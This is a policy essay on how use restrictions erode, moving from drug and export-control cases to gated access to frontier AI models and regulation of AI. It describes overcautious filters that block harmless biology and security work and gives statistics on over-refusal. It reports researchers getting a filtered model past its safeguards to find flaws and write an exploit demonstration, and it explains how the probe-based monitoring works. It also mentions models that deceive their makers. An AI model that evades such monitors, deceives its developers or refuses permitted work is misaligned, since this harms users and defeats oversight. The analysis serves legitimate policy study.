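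These figures don't show that iPLEDGE made matters worse. Women joined the earlier American survey voluntarily, and careful patients may have been more willing to take part. Monthly tests also find pregnancies that nobody would have reported before. MDedge reports that the FDA heard of 6,740 pregnancies from 1997 to 2017, 4,647 of them after iPLEDGE began. The national yearly average rose from about 230 to nearly 390, but better reporting could explain much of the increase. Annual reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and fell to between 218 and 310 after 2011, according to the NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy*. According to an editorial it cites, exposure was still unacceptably high, but the reports couldn't show whether iPLEDGE worked.

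Direct comparisons don't settle the question either. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of 9,912 courses of treatment at the health provider Kaiser Permanente as showing a significant fall in risk under iPLEDGE, but the 2025 paper says comparative data suggest no significant fall. The Kaiser study included only 29 exposed pregnancies across both programmes, so a few more or fewer could have changed the result.

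Isotretinoin's record is probably worse than thalidomide's partly because of who takes it. Only 5% of thalidomide patients were women who could become pregnant, and most patients had cancer. About half of isotretinoin prescriptions went to women and girls, most of them of childbearing age, and some were teenagers who didn't want to discuss sex with a dermatologist. A database that can stop a pharmacist from dispensing a drug still can't check whether a patient uses birth control. Steven Feldman, who wrote the sceptical half of Abroms and colleagues' article, pointed out that detecting a pregnancy early doesn't undo the fetus's exposure to the drug. People could also buy isotretinoin online without a prescription.

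In February 2026 the FDA loosened iPLEDGE. Doctors may now let patients take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment, but tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. A patient who misses the seven-day window for collecting the drug no longer has to wait before taking another test. The FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* gives the aim as reducing the burden while keeping use safe. The American Academy of Dermatology, whose members prescribe the drug, had been pushing for these changes since 2021.

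The FDA had some experience with home tests, having tolerated them since the pandemic, but its announcement includes no figures showing that the danger had fallen. The change therefore looks like a mild erosion of the restrictions, perhaps for good reasons. Patients had lost access to treatment when a new version of the database broke down in 2021, and the most easily verified tests are still required.

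### Choosing cases with hindsight

Nuclear safeguards and the restrictions on thalidomide are famous partly because they lasted. Anyone who starts with restrictions that lasted and then looks for a false premise in the argument will probably find one, because it has five premises and most are matters of degree. One could explain the case of commercial satellites after the fact in the same way, since they stayed on the American arms list for about fourteen years despite rival suppliers.

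A better way to test the argument from commercial pressure is to look at what happens when a missing premise becomes true. Khan's network gave countries a rival supplier, and three of them obtained centrifuge technology. When the main suppliers all saw an advantage in trading with India, they changed their rule for India and kept it for others. Both changes are what one would expect from commercial pressure, and neither piece of evidence depends on having chosen a restriction that lasted. France's cancelled sales in the 1970s show that a determined government can sometimes keep a rival supplier out.

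Researchers can also choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues compiled a list of international arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no precedent among them for verified limits on the major powers' development of an important weapon. This is stronger evidence than a few chosen examples, but governments sign treaties mainly when they expect to keep them, and the list leaves out proposals that failed.

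The drug cases offer something closer to a real prediction. In 1999 the abstract *S.T.E.P.S* suggested that thalidomide's registry could be a model for other dangerous drugs. Seven years later the iPLEDGE programme applied much the same method to isotretinoin. Two decades of data have not clearly shown that it prevented more pregnancies than the weaker programme before it. Someone who had studied only thalidomide would have expected a much better result.

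## Gated access to frontier models, from GPT-3 to Claude Fable

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, customers could not launch a product built on the model until OpenAI had reviewed the product. Thalidomide's registry had a similar rule, under which a pharmacist could not hand over the drug until someone had checked the patient. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were checking customers as well as products, and for a few weeks the US government decided which customers both companies could serve.

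### Reviewing GPT-3 products one at a time

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it could draft an advertisement or answer a question without special training for either. OpenAI let developers use it only through an API and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, most organisations couldn't run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API. Before a product could launch, reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky it was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse.

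OpenAI asked about open-endedness because a narrow product leaves less room for abuse. A spammer can do little with a shop's search box that uses GPT-3 to match questions to products, but a lot with a tool that writes any text on request. OpenAI therefore favoured products that kept to one topic, limited the length of replies or had a person check each reply. An answer on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended chatbots because people might become attached to them, misuse them, or ask them for medical or legal advice.

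Demand for GPT-3 grew quickly, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November the company ended its waiting list and let developers in supported countries start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safety had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free filter for harmful text. The company still reviewed products before launch. It also banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones, but it promised to allow more uses as its safeguards improved.

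A year later OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that developers no longer had to wait for a decision from 25 October 2022, or register their products from 9 November. OpenAI would monitor for violations instead. Three weeks later it launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot.

OpenAI had good evidence for loosening its cap on the length of GPT-3's replies. It had set the cap because it feared that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, but a trial with longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on violations, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The abuse OpenAI found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The evidence for ending the waiting list is weaker. OpenAI said it had become more confident that it could detect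 misuse, and it had stopped hundreds of people, but it didn't estimate how many it had missed.

Of OpenAI's rules, the one against chatbots is the hardest to reconcile with its later release of ChatGPT. The rule applied only to OpenAI's customers, but the reasons for it also applied to OpenAI. Training ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests had reduced the risk of misuse, but users could still become attached to it or rely on its legal advice.

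### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's rival programme

In April 2026 Anthropic considered one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to sell to the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a selected group of companies and agencies responsible for critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The restriction would lose much of its value once other companies built comparable models.

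OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often, and said it would admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams to the programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing. The Next Web, in its headline for *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, called the expansion a race with Mythos.

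By May OpenAI had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out.

| Model | Who can use it | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, assessing flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A few defenders who pass stricter checks | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them |

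OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more capable. Even verified defenders couldn't use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

The order of events suggests that each company was watching the other, though neither cited the other's release as a reason for its own. OpenAI's programme predated Mythos Preview by two months, so competition could explain the date and tone of the April announcement but not the programme itself. In June Anthropic said it would let security organisations apply for access "in a more systematic manner", roughly what OpenAI had offered since February.

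### One model with and without its filters

On 9 June Anthropic released two products with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that kept it from answering requests in certain areas. Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity filters, was available to Glasswing members. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones.

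When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic, by September the cybersecurity filter used a simple program called a probe to monitor the main model's internal activity in every conversation. The probe referred anything that looked related to hacking to a separate language model, and the two results together determined whether the conversation was blocked.

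The filters cover distillation as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Distillation means training a competing model on a huge number of another model's answers. A copy made this way might have no safeguards, so preventing it serves the public. The copy would also take business from Anthropic, so this is the only one of the exclusions that commercial pressure helps to enforce.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer such models to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. The June release was therefore close to a planned end to the restriction, except that Anthropic itself judged whether it had met its own condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards sufficient.

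Protection had clearly improved. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests for help with cyberattacks (The Hacker News, 2026). In more than 1,000 hours of testing under a public reward scheme, nobody found a general way around the filters. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test, which suggests that a longer test before launch would have been worthwhile.

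### The harmless requests that a filter blocks

A company chooses the score at which its filter blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin.

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people, because they far outnumber malicious users. Suppose 1,000 out of a million sessions are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the others will block 990 malicious sessions and 39,960 harmless ones. Almost 98% of the blocked sessions are harmless, although the filter blocks only about 4% of all sessions.

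Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News noted, that figure includes correct blocks, so it doesn't give the rate of mistakes. It also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed among users, since a biologist might see one in nearly every session and a novelist might never see one.

Security researchers soon reported that Fable 5 was blocking harmless work. SC Media cites one of them, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team at IBM that studies attacks. It also quotes Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who called the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" that would slow attackers but probably not stop the most determined. If Maor is right, the restriction mostly hinders defenders, who are less likely than determined attackers to keep looking for a way past it.

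Users mocked Fable 5's blocks on biology questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes someone who complained that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. The restrictions had more serious consequences for professional scientists. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. But when the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models, apart from the first participants in a new access programme.

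### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it turned both models off for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

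The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, it says, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

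The legal basis was doubtful too. The department had used a type of letter that tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. The department had earlier said that potential access alone does not count as a release of a technology. The department could reply that a foreign company might distil the model from the model's answers. But in the letter it cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and didn't explain why the ban should cover every foreigner.

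Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. This lack of detail also makes the order hard to judge by the test for erosion, which depends on a stated reason.

### The less restricted model returns first

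On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the ban on Fable 5, even though Fable was the version with more safeguards. The decision makes sense if officials trusted a short list of approved customers more than Fable's filters, which had to work on hundreds of millions of unvetted users.

The same day, OpenAI accepted a similar limit at the government's request and released its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by AsiaOne, objected that the administration was choosing winners "company by company", without a law or any oversight.

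So for a few days, neither company could win customers by releasing its strongest new model more freely than the other. But the limit didn't apply to Chinese open-weight models, which Nextgov reported were beginning to show similar hacking skills. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls were restricting only the organisations that most needed to test their own systems.

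The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

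Lifting the order looks more like justified relaxation than erosion. Protection against the reported technique had improved, and the danger was probably smaller than officials had first believed. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new filters were extremely strong. But the government did not publish its own evidence, and it was under pressure from customers and allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. Lobbying had already weakened a related measure, the executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to submit new models for testing before release. Chatham House reports that the period fell from the original 90 days to 30.

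### A limit that depends on other companies' models

In July Anthropic published a list of the security work that Fable 5 should and should not do. The model would help people fix known flaws, study old attacks and set up defences, but it would not write ransomware or other malware. It would also refuse authorised penetration tests, which are legitimate but look the same as real attacks, until Anthropic had better ways to check who was asking.

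Searching for unknown flaws fell between these categories. Anthropic decided to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find and, in principle, to let it find the rest. The reasoning is much the same as that behind foreign availability in export controls. If ten other models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 hardly hinders an attacker and leaves defenders with a worse tool.

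This limit will loosen as other models improve, even if Anthropic never edits the rule. Each time it loosens, Anthropic could correctly say that its own model adds little to what attackers already have. But if every company follows the same rule, the least cautious supplier sets the limit for all of them, and the overall danger may keep rising even though each company's decision looks reasonable. The American limits on computer exports had the same weakness, because they rose as the computers on the market became more powerful.

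### More biology in August

On 7 August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms or help a student with cell division. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) suggests that the 85% fall came mostly from the filter getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, rather than from a decision to block less. The company rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and trained the filter on new examples. It had also said in June that the first version was too broad and that it would narrow the filter. It had launched Fable 5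 with a crude filter rather than delay the model by weeks or months to build a better one.

Users certainly complained, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to listen, which suggests the other explanation, that it gave in. But it mainly unblocked questions that it had never considered dangerous, and it kept blocking the professional research that drug companies would pay most for, so it is hard to explain the change as giving in to its most valuable customers.

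Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't include how often the old and new filters missed one. If the old filter missed one dangerous request in 1,000 and the new one misses one in 100, ten times as many of those requests get through, regardless of how many students benefit from the change. Relaxing the filter in August was probably justified, but outsiders had to take Anthropic's word on the most important question, whether the new filter still catches dangerous requests.

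### Tools that return only a patch

Two weeks later Anthropic returned to the idea behind OpenAI's reviews of GPT-3, that a narrow product can make a general model safer. It connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans the software a company chooses and lists its flaws with proposed fixes. Customers can't talk to the model or ask it to write an exploit, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products in the same way.

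This kind of restriction should be harder to get around than a filter on a chatbot, because the customer can't type a request. It lets defenders use the stronger model without requiring Anthropic to check the purpose of every question. The tool could still be misused, because a list of flaws in a program is useful to anyone who wants to attack that program. Anthropic therefore intends it only for code that the customer owns.

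The narrow interface also lets Anthropic sell a dangerous skill without lifting the restriction on it. Companies that want secure software can buy the result, and only those that want to explore attacks themselves need access to the model. In 2020 OpenAI relied on customers to build narrow products and on its own staff to inspect them. Anthropic built its narrow product itself, so the inspection work didn't grow with each new customer.

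A tool with one button suits some uses better than others. It suits program repair, because a repair is a well-defined result that a person can check before installing it. It would be much less useful to a biologist exploring why a treatment fails, who doesn't know in advance which questions to ask.

### Searching for flaws becomes a permitted use

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let everyone use it to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have only that version. It also still blocked writing exploits.

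Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because the model was now allowed to look for flaws, so part of the improvement came from changing the rule. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 harmless requests, 30 of them from programmers searching their own code for flaws. Allowing such searches removes those 30 blocks even if the filter is no more accurate. Better filtering then has to remove only another 30 to reach 60%.

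There is good evidence that letting people search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 did little harm. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic already let everyone use Opus 5 for this, so allowing it with Fable 5.1 seems to have added little. Mythos 5.1 was better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, taking full control of a program in 17 cases compared with four. But the filter still applied to exploit writing. Anthropic also reports that the filter caught essentially all the examples in its test of harmful requests, and that Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to get around as Fable 5.

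Still, the test doesn't measure whether Fable 5.1 can find the rare, complicated flaws that worried Anthropic in July. The distinction between source code and compiled programs is also weaker than it looks, because attackers can read the source code of open-source software too. And the comparison with Opus 5 relies on a limit that Anthropic itself set. A company can loosen the rule for one model and then cite that model as a reason to loosen it for the next.

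The September change is therefore more plausibly a real shift in the boundary than the August one. It was probably justified for ordinary flaws, since defenders gained a useful tool and attackers could already get a similar one. For the most difficult flaws, Anthropic permitted something it had considered dangerous two months earlier, without publishing evidence that the danger had fallen. It left the biology safeguards unchanged because it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

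### Checking the customer

By December Anthropic had two programmes for customers who needed the excluded uses: the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for life scientists. Approved customers could use the latest model, Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions. The earlier Mythos 5.1 was available at launch only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

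Anthropic had moved from choosing a few partners to accepting applications, much as OpenAI had. Accepting applications needn't weaken a restriction, since a filter often can't tell a hospital's security team from a criminal by their questions alone. But each approved customer adds another group of employees who could misuse the model or lose a password, and a company that earns money from every approval has a reason to be lenient.

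In June Anthropic said it would store all Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and admitted that this put it at a disadvantage with customers. It later announced a system that would monitor prompts and replies automatically while they stayed on the customer's computers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that until that system is ready, some members of its cyber programme who were already exempt from storage can remain so. These are vetted customers, so the risk may be small. But Anthropic relaxed a safeguard on its least restricted model before the replacement was ready, which looks like an erosion of the programme's restrictions.

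By December, filters mattered more to scientists than the choice of model. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A biologist limited to Opus 5.5 would therefore lose little if Anthropic lifted the filters. But sending dangerous questions to an unfiltered Opus 5.5 instead of the stronger model would protect almost nobody. As weaker models improve, they need filters too if they are to work as a fallback.

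### What the exclusions cost the seller

Anthropic's price cuts suggest that it wanted to sell these models widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* gives the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $50 in April, $20 in June and $16 in December. Lower running costs may explain part of the fall, but a company that wanted to keep its model rare would have little reason to pass on the savings.

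When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it wanted to bring advanced AI to "as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". OpenAI calls a similar principle "democratized access". Both companies may sincerely believe that wide access does good, and both also need the revenue. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so if Anthropic had kept it private, it would have given up sales of its most expensive public product while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public.

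Keeping the filters cost Anthropic far less. If all of its revenue, $14 billion a year at February's rate, had come from Fable 5, and it had lost the full payment for 5% of sessions, it would have given up about $700 million a year. The real loss was probably smaller because customers still got an answer from Opus, although some security firms and drug companies may have taken all their business elsewhere.

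Commercial pressure to release the model was therefore much stronger than pressure to allow the blocked uses. This fits what happened, since the model went from a few selected partners to the general public in about two months, while the filters on writing exploits and on virology were still in place six months later. A rule that confined Claude to games and stories would instead block most use, because it would forbid the programming and office work that make up most of the other 95% of sessions.

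## What could make a use restriction on AI last

A company that confined its model to games and stories would lose programmers and office workers to a rival. Those customers would have fewer places to go if a law imposed the same limit on every company. Anyone who wants a restriction on AI to last has to make at least one premise of the argument from commercial pressure false. Legislators have mostly tried to do this by restricting all suppliers at once.

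### Europe's bans and its postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that restricts AI by use. A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, lists the practices that Article 5 forbids. They include scoring people on their social behaviour, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. The ban on inferring emotions is a clear domain restriction, because it exempts medical and safety uses. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales. The bans also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a company that obeys them doesn't lose European customers to a law-abiding rival.

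The act allows a second group of uses, which it classes as high-risk, but attaches duties to them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the examples. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for instance, has to manage the software's risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

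In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in implementing the AI Act, which the European Commission declined to propose at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reports that Airbus, Lufthansa and the AI company Mistral were among those behind the letter. By November the Commission was considering softer rules after a backlash from large technology companies and the US government, according to Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*. The heads of Ericsson, SAP and Siemens added to the industry pressure during the final negotiations, as Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* describes.

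The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was true, and the Commission itself had twice missed deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A duty that neither companies nor inspectors know how to interpret wouldn't protect many job applicants. But the danger to applicants had not fallen, and no other safeguard had replaced the duties, so by the usual test the delay is erosion, though with a better reason than most. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for another delay.

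The amending law also added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Developers may still build models that can make such images. A company breaks the law if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

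The bans on uses with few respectable customers expanded, while the duties were delayed for hiring and lending, where thousands of businesses want to use AI. This fits the premise about the value gap, but the difference may also arise because bans depend less on technical standards.

### A ban on a level of capability

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would go much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

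The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That threshold is a hundredth of the cap Aguirre proposed. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

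The bill's broadest provision would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The traits include the capacity to automate AI research, deceive people and help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so the bill would apparently outlaw products already on sale.

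The bill would restrict capabilities rather than domains. Permitted and excluded uses can depend on the same capability, and the bill avoids this problem by giving up both. A model that can deceive people would be illegal even if a games studio used it only to play a murder suspect. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that banning more capable AI would mean giving up medical advances and lower costs for families. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too.

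The ban would also apply only to people subject to American law. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but some people in the industry object to a compulsory pause before other countries have agreed to one. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although employees of several AI companies endorsed it. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that designs and builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

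### Why the states regulate developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but none of them forbids a particular line of business. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

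Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why a legislature might prefer to regulate AI developers rather than uses of AI. Some of the most serious dangers, such as a model that deceives its makers or an employee who sabotages a safety system, can arise before anyone uses the model. Rules on use also burden every business that adopts AI, while only five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems. They would therefore apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing.

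That reasoning applies better to catastrophic risks than to everyday ones. A developer could comply with all three state laws and still sell legal advice, diagnoses or loan decisions, so these laws don't make it easier for a company to stay out of those markets.

### Proving that a model isn't giving legal advice

Even a law that binds every supplier has to be enforced. Liability helps because victims have a reason to look for violators, as when a landlord loses money on a badly drafted lease and wants to find out who wrote it. The lawyer's essay on defining a ban argues for strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, and for penalties too large to write off as a business expense. It compares an AI ban to tax law, and guesses that multinationals avoid perhaps 80% of the intended effect of tax rules. But lawsuits are of little use when victims can't trace the harm or when the harm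 would be catastrophic.

Auditors can look for violations before anyone is harmed. Suppose a company may sell its model only for entertainment, but in one conversation out of 10,000 a lawyer uses it to draft a contract. An auditor who reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of finding at least one of these. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000. Software could do the reading, but it would have as much trouble as a person in telling a real contract from one written for a play.

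The auditor also sees only the conversations that the company hands over. The company can copy its model to another data centre without leaving anything missing from the first, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in a plant's accounts. Testing the model doesn't show how it is being used either, because a model that can draft leases has that skill whether or not anyone is using it.

Customers' business records may be better evidence of excluded uses than their prompts. These uses create commercial pressure because they are worth a lot of money, and paying for them leaves records. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system signs a contract, pays invoices and trains its staff, so an inspector could find the system without reading any prompts. Checking these records wouldn't catch people asking a chatbot about a rash, or a developer using its own model in secret.

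Some researchers want to collect evidence from the chips that run AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours hardware that can securely confirm what software it is running and record training runs. Such hardware might reveal that someone had retrained a model to remove its safeguards, but not why a user wanted a lease. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties.

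Another approach is to embed evaluators in AI companies. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Embedded evaluators could see internal uses that never produce an invoice. However, the proposal is meant to control the pace of development, and someone would still need the authority to act on what the evaluators found.

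The authority to stop an AI system is often missing. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and autonomous agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are rough. Perez also examined 40 laws and other AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping systems.

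### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Taking the decision away from AI companies isn't enough to make a restriction last. The EU institutions postponed the high-risk duties even though they don't sell AI. Companies can lobby whoever decides, and governments have their own worries about investment and relations with Washington. Sanders and Casar would give the decision to a cabinet department advised by a board of experts, but the president can dismiss the department's head, and President Trump has described AI as a race that the United States must win. A commission whose members serve fixed terms and whose budget doesn't depend on approving products would be harder to pressure.

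The burden of proof may matter as much as the choice of gatekeeper. Suppose a rule forbids a model to calculate drug doses until its rate of dangerous mistakes is below one in 10,000. The company tests it on 3,000 cases and finds no mistakes. A model with a rate of one in 1,000, ten times the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. If the company has to prove that the model is safe, the ban stays until the model has passed about 30,000 cases without a mistake. If the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, the ban ends now, because the regulator has no mistakes to cite as evidence.

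American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, but when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, nobody had to show that the danger had fallen. Fable 5 returned in stages after Anthropic had trained a filter against the reported weakness. Perez treats this as a rare example of lifting a restriction on the basis of evidence, although the government had not published the standard that the filter had to meet.

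Publishing the standard in advance stops a gatekeeper from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results. California's law is a small step towards this. It requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company still writes the framework, and it can justify a change by saying that competitors are moving faster.

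The lawyer's essay proposes thresholds for AI as precise as those in arms control, such as the limit on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But a precise threshold can fail to cover dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many larger models in mathematics and programming. A limit on a model's error rate or its success at a dangerous task would be harder to evade than a limit on computing, though someone would have to keep the test secret and up to date.

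### Selling excluded uses to verified customers

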